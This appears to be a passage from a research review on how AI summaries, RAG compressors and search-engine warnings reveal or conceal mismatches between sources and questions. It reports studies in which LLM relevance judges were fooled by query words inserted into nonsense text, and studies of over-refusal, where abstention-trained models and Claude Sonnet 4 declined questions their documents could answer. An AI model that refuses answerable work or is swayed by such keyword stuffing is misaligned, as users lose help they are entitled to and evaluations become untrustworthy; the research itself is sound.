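The check also has to measure whether the source answers the question, not only whether the two are about the same thing. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about telecoms documents in Khmer. It defined context relevance as the similarity between the question and the retrieved text, as a dense retriever would measure it. Context relevance was about 0.72, even though the passage with the answer was among the three retrieved for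 only 28.5% of the questions. The best model scored 0.86 for faithfulness but 0.30 for factual correctness.

The retrieval was slightly better than the 28.5% figure implies, because 70% of the searches found at least one passage from the right document, and other passages may have contained part of the answer. But another result from the study confirms that similarity is a poor guide. The retrieval method whose top results were most similar to the questions found the right passage less than half as often as the best method.

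Finally, the result helps only if the reader sees it or the system acts on it. Developers typically average these scores over a set of test questions to compare versions of a system. An average can show that a version often retrieves poor sources, but a reader of summary A can't learn from it that this particular paper is one of them.

Kim and colleagues show that filtering out irrelevant passages can help. They trained a small model on the experts' judgements to do this, and combined the filter with a second search based on a first draft of the answer. On five sets of medical questions, the combination raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points compared with using no retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three, where it already did well. Neither the filter nor the second search gave consistent gains alone. For a question like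 the creatine one, a filter might remove every source, and the system would then have to say it had found no direct evidence.

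## When another model reads the summary

A language model can replace the human reader in two ways. In tests of search engines, it can grade how relevant each source is to a question. In a RAG system, it can answer from another model's summary of the retrieved sources. Developers do both partly to save money, because they pay for the amount of text a model reads. The people in the earlier experiments could usually open a source if its summary left them unsure, but these models usually have only the text they receive.

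### Grading passages from neutral summaries

Mohtadi and colleagues tested the first arrangement by having GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B grade passages from three TREC collections on the four-grade passage scale. The models graded each passage from its full text and from summaries of about 80 and 120 tokens. GPT-4o wrote the summaries without seeing the question. The researchers told it to keep names, dates and numbers exactly as written, so a summary of the creatine abstract would probably have included the men's ages.

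The table shows the share of passages graded "irrelevant". The human assessors had read the full passages.

| Collection | Human assessors | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, 80 tokens | Llama, full text | Llama, 80 tokens | Llama, 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 55.0% | 46.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| TREC 2020 | 68.3% | 56.7% | 60.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 62.7% |
| TREC 2024 | 37.3% | 21.1% | 26.1% | 21.0% | 13.3% | 35.9% |

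When it read summaries, GPT-4o called more passages irrelevant, which brought its totals closer to the human totals. The 120-token summaries had almost the same effect as the shorter ones. This fits the idea that neutral summaries expose weak matches. But GPT-4o would also have called more passages irrelevant if the summaries had dropped the one useful sentence in a good passage.

GPT-4o's agreement with the assessors on the four grades hardly changed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it went from 0.582 to 0.583 for 2019 and from 0.560 to 0.561 for 2020, and stayed at 0.493 for 2024. Agreement should have risen noticeably if exposing weak matches had been the main effect.

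Most of the shift came from the "related" grade, which the creatine abstract would probably get. The share of passages that GPT-4o placed in the top two grades fell only from 20.2% to 18.6%, from 15.1% to 14.1% and from 21.8% to 21.5%. If only those two grades count as relevant, summaries made little difference to how many passages GPT-4o accepted.

Llama's results are harder to interpret. It labeled more passages irrelevant in all three collections with 120-token summaries, but far fewer in two of them with 80-token summaries. For TREC 2020, the share labeled irrelevant rose from 30% with the shorter summaries to 63% with the longer ones, an increase that seems too large to be explained by the added content.

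The 2019 and 2020 passages were also so short that summarising them removed little text. The 2024 passages averaged about 363 tokens, and GPT-4o's shift was largest on those passages.

None of the summaries was tailored, so the study can't show whether tailoring would have pushed the grades the other way. The researchers could easily add a tailored version by showing the question to the model that writes the summaries.

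The shift probably matters little for ranking search engines, because GPT-4o, when grading from summaries, ranked the competing systems in almost the same order as the human assessors did. Errors that affect every system alike don't change the ranking, but they can still mislead someone relying on the grade of a single source.

### Question words and inflated grades

Some older evidence suggests how a model might respond to tailored summaries. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models available by mid-2024 on 4,222 TREC passages. Human assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4, given a minimal prompt, judged 53% relevant. The assessors disagreed with 44% of GPT-4's "relevant" judgements but only 8% of its "irrelevant" ones.

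The passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. To test whether the words themselves caused these errors, the researchers made nonsense passages of 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant".

They also inserted queries into real passages that both GPT-4 and the assessors had judged irrelevant. GPT-4 then made mistakes more often, but mostly raised the grade only to "related". GPT-4o was largely unaffected, especially with nonsense passages.

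Later studies disagree about how far the weakness persists. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) found that GPT-4o and a small Llama model almost never gave unrelated text a high grade when query words were inserted into it. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that models' relevance grades can still depend heavily on superficial wording and passage length. The 26% figure is best read as a result for one early model and one prompt.

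A tailored summary may have a similar effect, because its writer also adds the question's words to the description of a source that may be only weakly relevant. This is an inference, since none of these studies gave the models tailored summaries. The effect could be stronger than in the experiment, which inserted the query into nonsense text, because a summary like "Creatine may support memory in older adults" is a fluent sentence.

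The summary could also mislead a model that gives no special weight to matching words. A careful grader that reads only the summary has good reason to think the paper is relevant, much as a snippet could mislead Kazai and colleagues' human judges. GPT-4o's resistance to inserted words would not help, because the grader would have understood the summary correctly.

### How RECOMP learns to summarise, or to write nothing

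In the second arrangement, the summary is an intermediate step that users may never see. Researchers call the model that writes it a compressor. In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained a compressor to shorten five retrieved documents to a few dozen tokens based on the question.

They first asked GPT-3.5 for a two-sentence summary that could be used to answer the question. Then they had another model, Flan-UL2, answer the question with the summary and without any sources, and scored both answers against the correct one. The compressor's training target followed this rule:

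Target = empty summary, if score(question + summary) < score(question alone)

The researchers used a summary as a training target only if it improved the answer, and discarded the other examples. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the remaining summaries.

An empty summary is a sensible response to unhelpful sources, because the answering model can then rely on what it already knows. In three sets of questions, 25%, 16% and 4% of the training targets were empty. The 4% was for HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several documents. For that set, the researchers made summaries only when the retrieved documents contained the answer.

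But the rule trains the compressor to do something narrower than recognise a poor match. The score was whether the answer was right, so an empty target meant that Flan-UL2 had been right without the summary and wrong with it. If it was wrong both times, the example was discarded for lack of improvement. This is likely when the sources don't answer the question and the model can't answer it unaided. The compressor therefore wasn't trained on questions like the creatine one, where the best response is that the sources don't settle the matter.

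One of the paper's analyses comes close to testing concealment. Using Natural Questions, a standard question set, Xu and colleagues looked at cases where the text given to Flan-UL2 lacked the correct answer and counted how often the model copied an answer from the text anyway.

| Text given to the answering model | Average length in tokens | Text contains the correct answer | Answer copied when the correct one is missing |
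|---|---|---|---|
| Five full documents | 660 | 57% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5's tailored summary | 56 | 45% | 85% |
| Trained compressor's summary | 36 | 34% | 39% |

The researchers suggested that tailored summaries may contain sentences that only seem to answer the question. The difference between 81% and 85% is small, and each row covers a different group of questions. Even so, GPT-3.5's summaries were less than a tenth as long as the documents, so they contained far fewer wrong answers to copy.

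Training greatly reduced the copying, perhaps partly because an empty summary contains nothing to copy, but it did not make the answers more accurate. Flan-UL2 answered 37.0% of the questions correctly with the trained compressor's summaries and 37.1% with GPT-3.5's, compared with 39.4% with the full documents and 22.0% with no sources.

Training may also have encouraged unsupported claims, because it rewarded summaries for leading to the right answer and not for describing the documents accurately. The researchers checked 30 non-empty summaries from each model and judged 27 of GPT-3.5's fully faithful, but only 24 of the trained compressor's. With so few summaries, that difference could easily be chance. All 30 of the compressor's summaries contained enough information to answer the question, so they would probably have passed a test for sufficient context.

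### Newer compressors and irrelevant sources

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, built a compressor for search agents, which can search several times before they answer. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick out the useful passage from ten candidates, then trained it on about 1.5 million summaries written by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini was told to collect the facts relevant to the question but not to answer it. This instruction is more cautious than RECOMP's, which asked for a summary that could be used to answer the question.

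Without the first step, the smaller of two agents did worse than a comparable agent with no compressor, and the larger agent's training collapsed. With both steps, the smaller agent's average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 34.7% and the larger one's from 43.1% to 44.4%, while the text they read shrank by about a third. The agents with summaries could also search more often and retrieve more passages each time, so compression may not account for all of the improvement.

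The study did not systematically test the compressor on questions with only irrelevant sources, but one of the researchers read 100 summaries and judged that 14 had lost information needed for the answer. The examples of these failures are more encouraging than the count alone.

One question was what "HP" means in the game *War and Order*, where it stands for hit points or health points, but the retrieved documents were about Hewlett-Packard. The compressor made this mismatch clear by writing that the documents discussed HP's software and technology but did not explain the term in the game. For a question about the next episode of the series *Scandal*, it wrote that the documents mainly covered a Japanese boy band, a question-and-answer site and a South Korean film. *RECON* lists both summaries as failures, but judging by the excerpts it prints, the documents did not contain the answers.

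These summaries are more useful than an empty one, which would leave the second model unable to tell whether the search found nothing or found sources that didn't fit. RECON's summaries state the problem, so the agent can search again with different words. But two examples don't show how often this happens, and Hewlett-Packard is much easier to recognise as a poor match than a creatine study with the wrong participants.

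Other compressors are trained to handle irrelevant sources. *ACoRN* (2025) describes one trained on useful documents mixed with irrelevant and factually wrong ones, so that it learns to find the answer among them. The paper counts a document as useful if the correct answer appears in it. This test doesn't suit the creatine question, since a bare "yes" or "no" could appear in almost any document. *AttnComp* (2025) trains a compressor to direct its attention away from all the documents when none are relevant, so that it can filter out the whole set. This would protect the second model from a bad list, but a system that removed every imperfect match would also lose evidence like the warfarin trials.

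### Details lost between the models

Suppose a compressor turns the creatine abstract into summary A, "Creatine improved cognitive performance compared with placebo", and a second model has to answer the user's question from it. The second model can't report details that A leaves out, so it could reasonably answer with a cautious "yes". With the full abstract, or even neutral summary N, a competent model could explain how weak the evidence is.

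A more capable second model would not solve this, because the missing details are not in its input. It might detect that A doesn't include who took part, and it could look for the paper if the system allowed another search. In a pipeline like RECOMP's, however, it receives only the summary.

An answer can agree with the summary without having any support in the original source, as with summary B earlier. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calls counting such agreement as support "attribution laundering". Mody had one model answer 944 questions from different versions of the same retrieved passages. An automatic judge then scored citation precision, roughly the share of citations that supported the statements they were attached to.

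| Text the answering model read | Precision, checked against that text | Precision, checked against the original sources |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Extracted sentences | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RECOMP-style summary | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Anyone who checked only the summaries would conclude that compression had greatly improved both the citations and the faithfulness of whole answers. The summaries did not support 17% of the claims, but the sources did not support 88% of them.

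The true loss may be different from these figures. An extracted sentence comes with a record of its source, but a newly written summary doesn't, so a program had to search for source sentences that supported it. The program gave no credit if it found none, and it could miss support spread over several sentences. The same model searched for the support and scored the citations, and nobody compared its scores with human judgements. Mody warns that the errors could make the scores too high or too low.

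*EffComp* (2026) also checked compressed sources for unsupported text, using three small commercial models to judge whether the original fully supported each compressed version. They found unsupported material in 53% of the versions by RECOMP's summarising compressor, 34% of those by a compressor called CompAct, and 25% of those by EffComp itself. EffComp extracts text from the source, so it should invent very little. Some of its 25% may be errors by the judges, or cases where cutting words changed the meaning of what remained. The other two figures are probably too high for the same reasons.

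Both studies looked for unsupported claims, not for concealment. RECON's hand count of 14 lossy summaries in 100 is closer to the evidence the claim requires, but it covers lost answers and not lost warnings that a source fits the question poorly.

### Whether removing distractions makes up for the loss

Compression also helps, because retrieved documents contain much that can mislead a model. RECOMP estimated the possible gain by giving Flan-UL2 only the sentence that worked best for each question. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 60%, compared with 39% when it read all five documents. No real compressor could match this, since RECOMP used the correct answers to choose the sentences, but it shows how much the surrounding text can lower accuracy.

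How much a summary helps depends on the model that reads it. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, gave 20 models the same 500 HotpotQA questions, once with all the supplied paragraphs and once with the same stored set of texts compressed by RECOMP. Compression raised the weakest model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points and lowered the strongest model's by 0.2. The gap between the two shrank from 31.8 points to 7.8.

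A strong model can presumably ignore much of the distracting material without help, so it gains less from a summary. It also loses details that it could have used but a weaker model would have missed. Compression corrected some answers and spoiled others, in proportions that varied by model, so the strongest model may have lost some correct answers even though its net change was only −0.2. RECON's results are similar, with a larger gain for the smaller agent.

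The compressor matters too. On the same HotpotQA questions, a compressor called EXIT preserved 84% of the gap between the weakest and strongest models, while RECOMP preserved only 25%. Across combinations of compressor and question set, compression changed average accuracy by between −2.7 and +18.4 points. The largest gain partly reflects an unequal comparison, because that compressor could draw on up to 20 paragraphs while the models without it received only eight.

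The argument that compression helps by removing distracting text is therefore strongest for small, cheap models. For the best current models, the main advantage of compression may be lower cost. Whether that justifies the lost detail depends on the questions people ask.

Most of these tests used questions with short factual answers, such as a name or a date. A sentence that doesn't help produce such an answer is a distraction, so a compressor should remove it. A compressor trained on these questions could easily learn to drop the creatine abstract's sentence about who took part, because that sentence doesn't report an effect on memory.

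## Ways to make a mismatch visible

A summary can omit who took part in a study because nobody asked the model or program for that detail. Designers can ask for it, or they can add a warning beside the result, as search engines have done for years.

### Notices about missing words

In late 2011, Google began routinely ignoring some of the words people searched for. RBA's *Google shows missing search terms* (2014) complained that searchers then had to view a whole page to check that it contained all their words. Google tried crossing out the dropped words under a result, then settled on listing them after the word "Missing". In 2018 it added a link that made the missing word required, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Snippet Shows "Must Include" When Query Doesn't Match* (2018). By 2021 the legal research service Lexis+ had both features, which LexisNexis' *Knowledge & Research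 Consultant Research Tip* (2021) recommends for refining a search.

These notices can expose a mismatch in entity or population when the page lacks the word for it. They address the problem Kazai and colleagues' judges reported most often, missing query words. But Google would show no notice for the creatine paper, because its background sentence contains "creatine", "memory", "older" and "adults".

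Checking whether a question's words appear in a source can reveal that the source is off topic, but an experiment suggests that this check generally catches few sources that are on topic but don't answer the question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, measured what share of a question's words appeared in a passage. When they compared questions that the passage answered with unrelated questions, the answerable one had the higher share in about 99% of pairs. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage, the figure fell to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

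A notice that a search word is missing takes little time to read, but it can raise false alarms. A page about running shoes may be just what someone searching for "jogging shoes" wants, even if it never uses the word "jogging". Readers also can't be sure whether the word is missing from the page or only from the snippet. Search Engine Roundtable described the notice as listing words absent from the snippet, and those words could still be on the page.

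It is unclear whether Google still shows the label. Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce it even while reporting on it. Google's current help page on how results relate to a search describes a panel that lists the search words, or related words, a result contains. The page does not mention missing words, and readers have to open the panel from a menu beside each result.

### Messages that no result fits well

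In April 2020 Google began showing a message when it had not found anything that matched a search particularly well. The results stayed visible below the message, and Google suggested other searches where it could (Tucker, *Getting to great matches in Google Search*, 2020). During testing, Google had hidden the results behind a button (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Launches Search Tips For Queries That Do Not Return Great Matches*, 2020). Showing them was probably the better choice, because an imperfect result may still be the best evidence available.

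The message works well when nobody has studied the question, because every result is then a poor match. But it applies to the whole list, so readers can't learn from it that one paper tested young men and another tested a different supplement.

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured how often Google showed its warnings. In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, they ran a total of 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. About 1% of the queries produced a warning, and at least 98% of those warnings were about poor matches. Google was therefore still using the poor-match warning in September 2024, and an undated Google help page still describes it. Long queries were the most likely to trigger it, which is encouraging because Kazai and colleagues' judges tended to overrate pages for long queries.

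A second message, which Google added in 2022, concerns the quality of the results rather than how well they match the query: "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search." Robertson and colleagues found it on only 0.02% of queries in 2023, and in August 2024 it stopped appearing in their searches, although the results had hardly improved. Google's *Reliable results on Search* still describes this message, so either the help page is out of date or Google has brought the message back.

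A fluent answer can undermine the message about poor matches shown above it, as happened with one of the invented idioms in 2025.

### Google's filter for false premises

In 2022 Google announced that it had trained its systems to detect questions with false premises. Its example was "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". Google had responded with a featured snippet (an extract shown in a box above the results) that gave the correct date of Lincoln's assassination. But the snippet answered a different question, and it seemed to imply that the cartoon dog was the assassin.

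Google reported that the update reduced featured snippets for such questions by 40%. It did not say how common the snippets had been, how it measured the reduction, or how many useful snippets the update removed by mistake.

The filter also removes a misleading answer without correcting the question's false premise. Someone who sees no snippet may assume that Google has no quick answer. A sentence such as "Snoopy is a cartoon character, and John Wilkes Booth killed Lincoln" would expose the mismatch, but the system would have to identify the false premise correctly.

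Google has not made clear whether this filter still operates. Featured snippets are still in use, though. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Falls Back To Featured Snippets When AI Overviews Don't Generate* (2026) reports that Google sometimes shows one when it can't generate an AI Overview. Google (2024) said it had built better detection of nonsensical queries that should not get an Overview, but people were still getting explanations of invented idioms in April 2025.

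### Summaries in two parts

A two-part summary first describes what the source studied, then what it says about the question. For the creatine paper, it might read:

- **What it studied:** Reaction time and digit span (a memory test) in 40 sleep-deprived men aged 19 to 28, on creatine or placebo for seven days.
- **On your question:** No direct evidence, since it did not include older adults. In these young men, memory scores were no better with creatine.

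The first part works best if the model writes it without the question in its prompt, so the question can't affect which details the model includes. A search tool could write this part once and reuse it for every user. The prompt should still ask for the participants, treatment, comparison and outcomes, since models often omit a study's limits even when they aren't given a question.

Splitting the summary gives the reader some protection if the second part is bad. Suppose the second part read only, "Creatine improved cognitive performance compared with placebo", as summary A does. A reader could still see from the first part that the participants were tired young men and that the study included a memory test whose result the second part left out.

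The second part is useful when the relevant material is a small part of the source, like the creatine trial in the care-home report.

This format, like a structured abstract, can expose mismatches in population, intervention, comparison, outcome and entity. It is less helpful with dates and does not prevent spin.

The main drawback is length. The example has 44 words and summary A has seven, so a page of ten results would grow from 70 words to 440. The example is only 16 words shorter than the invented 60-word abstract, though real abstracts are often three times as long as that.

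None of the reader experiments described so far tested this format. The nearest equivalent is Mcdonald and Chen's mixed extracts, which did well when people were searching. Hashavit and colleagues' results on health snippets also suggest that readers benefit from seeing a page's overall conclusion. Neither result shows that describing the study would reduce false acceptances.

### Fixed fields

A tool can also put the details in a table and set them beside the question:

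| Field | Question | Creatine paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Older adults | Men aged 19 to 28, awake for 24 hours | Age and lack of sleep |
| Intervention | Creatine | Creatine for seven days | None, unless the reader means long-term use |
| Comparison | Not stated | Placebo | None |
| Outcome | Memory | Reaction time; digit span | Only digit span tests memory |

Fields make omissions easy to notice, as the headings of a structured abstract do. Readers can also compare many papers by scanning one column. A field for the date could prompt them to check for later changes.

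There is good reason to expect fields to help, because GRADE reviewers compare the same four elements when they judge indirectness, and some of Schott and colleagues' participants asked for similar details. Neither is experimental evidence that readers make fewer mistakes with the fields.

The fields suit clinical trials and little else, and would be useless for a question about what a saying means. They also have to be filled in accurately, and Elicit warns that its tool can misunderstand what a source refers to. If a model took "older adults" from the creatine paper's background sentence and entered it under "Population", the table would mislead readers more than most one-line summaries, because they expect a table to be exact.

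### A quoted sentence from the source

Another option is to quote the source sentence that supports the summary. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI chatbot users, who tended to prefer designs with excerpts from the sources. Excerpts made checking easier and made it clear what the chatbot had taken from the source.

For summary A, the quotation would be "Reaction time was 8% faster with creatine than with placebo." This exposes the mismatch in outcome by showing that "cognitive performance" meant reaction time, but it doesn't show the men's ages.

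For summary B, "Creatine may support memory in older adults", the best supporting quotation is "Creatine has been proposed as an aid to memory in older adults." A careful reader will notice the word "proposed", but others will probably take the sentence as confirmation. One quotation therefore guards better against invented claims than against a poor match. Adding the sentence that says who took part would fix the creatine case but take up another line.

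### Permission to say that the source doesn't answer

The simplest change is to let the model write "this source does not address the question" where RECOMP would leave the summary empty.

Allowing models to decline a question has worked poorly on its own. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions whose documents were insufficient, and refused up to 30% of those whose documents were sufficient. All 12 were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so leading systems may do much better.

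The wording of a refusal matters too. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the game *Minecraft*, including 300 about features added after the date of the supplied documents. One question was about copper horse armour, which gives four points of protection. One model correctly replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Another denied that the item existed and said it would give zero points. A third, working without the documents, made up a figure of eight.

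The difference between admitting a gap and denying the premise also applies to research. After reading the creatine paper, a model can write that the study did not include older adults, but it can't conclude that nobody has tested creatine in older adults or that it doesn't help them.

On average, models said they couldn't answer 17% of the unanswerable questions when given no documents and 56% when given five retrieved passages. When the models could ask for more searches, the rate fell to 46%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes, which is a mismatch in entity.

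Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with how often its answers mentioned the gap when it had documents. More capable models may therefore still have this problem unless developers train them to mention the gap.

### When refusals hide useful evidence

Training a model to refuse when the documents don't contain an answer can make it refuse when they do. Thakur and colleagues compared a small model with a version that other researchers had trained to abstain. The training raised correct refusals from 36% to 89%, but the trained model attempted only 44% of the questions it could have answered from the documents. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found a milder form of the problem in other models. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, declined about 26% of the time when it had enough information.

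In literature searches, even a correct refusal can be unhelpful, because it can hide indirect evidence such as the warfarin trials. A more useful summary would be "Did not include dialysis patients; in other patients, warfarin roughly tripled bleeding," which shows the mismatch and keeps the result. A flat refusal is best kept for sources with no relevant evidence, even indirect.

A model may also misjudge the fit, especially if it belongs to the same system that chose the source. Chen, Hua and Xiao paired sufficient documents with closely matched insufficient ones to test how well systems could tell them apart. A leading commercial model ranked the sufficient document higher in about 78% of pairs, and the researchers' own system, which combines three small models, did so in about 84%. Both results are far better than chance, but a warning based on either system would still often be wrong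 on difficult cases.

Fields and quotations that describe a source show a mismatch better than a relevance rating does. A reader who sees "men aged 19 to 28" can judge whether the study fits their question, without having to trust the system's rating of "weak match".

### Colour-coded confidence in an AI search tool

The best evidence that a warning can change people's decisions comes from a shopping experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues. It first appeared as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), and the final version appeared at the CHI conference as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025).

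In the first of two experiments, 90 people chose between pairs of sports utility vehicles. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an ordinary search engine based on Bing or to an AI tool based on GPT-3.5. In the last of the five choices, the AI tool tended to get the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space wrong, giving the figure with the seats up instead of folded down.

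| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice where the AI tool tended to err | 93% | 47% |

People with the AI tool worked twice as fast and were just as accurate until the tool made a mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer refined the query or checked one of the measurements. Afterwards, people rated the two tools as about equally reliable.

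In the second experiment, 120 people were given an AI tool based on GPT-3. For some of them, the tool highlighted measurements in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less as it wrote the answer, and in green if the probability was higher.

| Highlighting | Correct on the choice where the tool tended to err |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

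Highlighting roughly doubled accuracy, mainly because people asked follow-up questions when they saw red, which took extra time. Highlighting did not reduce accuracy on the easy choices, and ratings of reliability and overall experience did not fall significantly.

However, the test conditions favoured the warning. The researchers gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last choice, so red highlighting appeared mostly where the answer was likely to be wrong. A real tool would raise more false alarms and miss more errors. Even under these conditions, over 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

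### Low confidence and weak matches

The colours showed how sure the model was of a number, not how well a source fits the question. A model that copies "8% faster" from the creatine abstract will be almost certain of the number, so the tool would mark it green. The match is still poor, because the number is about reaction time in tired young men.

The tool can also flag text from a relevant source. If the scanned report of a creatine trial in older adults has a smudged number in its results table, a model may have low confidence in whether it is 3 or 8. The tool would mark the number red even though the trial is exactly what the reader needs.

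The 4Runner mistake falls somewhere between the two. The tool gave one measurement in place of another, which is similar to a mismatch in outcome. When the model's probability is split between two measurements, the one it writes may have a low probability, so a confidence warning can catch the mistake. The warning can't catch it if the model gives the wrong measurement a high probability.

Green highlighting on a poor match could do harm, because readers may take it as approval of the source. A tool that warns about both uncertain numbers and poor matches should therefore label the two separately, for example "number uncertain" and "different age group".

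### Whether readers notice warnings and understand them

Warren and colleagues tested labels on a much larger scale, with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a high or low confidence rating, source labels, both or neither.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62, so the labels had a small effect. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of label no longer affected their trust in the chatbot. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was correct, so the experiment shows how much labels influence people but not whether accurate labels would help them.

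The low ratings may have had little effect partly because readers disagree about what confidence means. In the interviews, some people read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

Warnings can also make people too wary of accurate information. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Robertson and colleagues report that warnings on search results generally seem to help people judge poor or biased results, but that warnings that a source's reputation is unknown may slightly reduce trust in accurate sources.

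A label such as "partial match" would probably be misunderstood in similar ways. *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) notes that search labels such as "Highly Cited" rarely explain where they come from or what they mean, so readers have to guess. A label that states the mismatch, such as "Tested only men aged 19 to 28", is longer but needs no explanation. None of these studies tested a label of that kind, so it is unclear how many readers would act on one.
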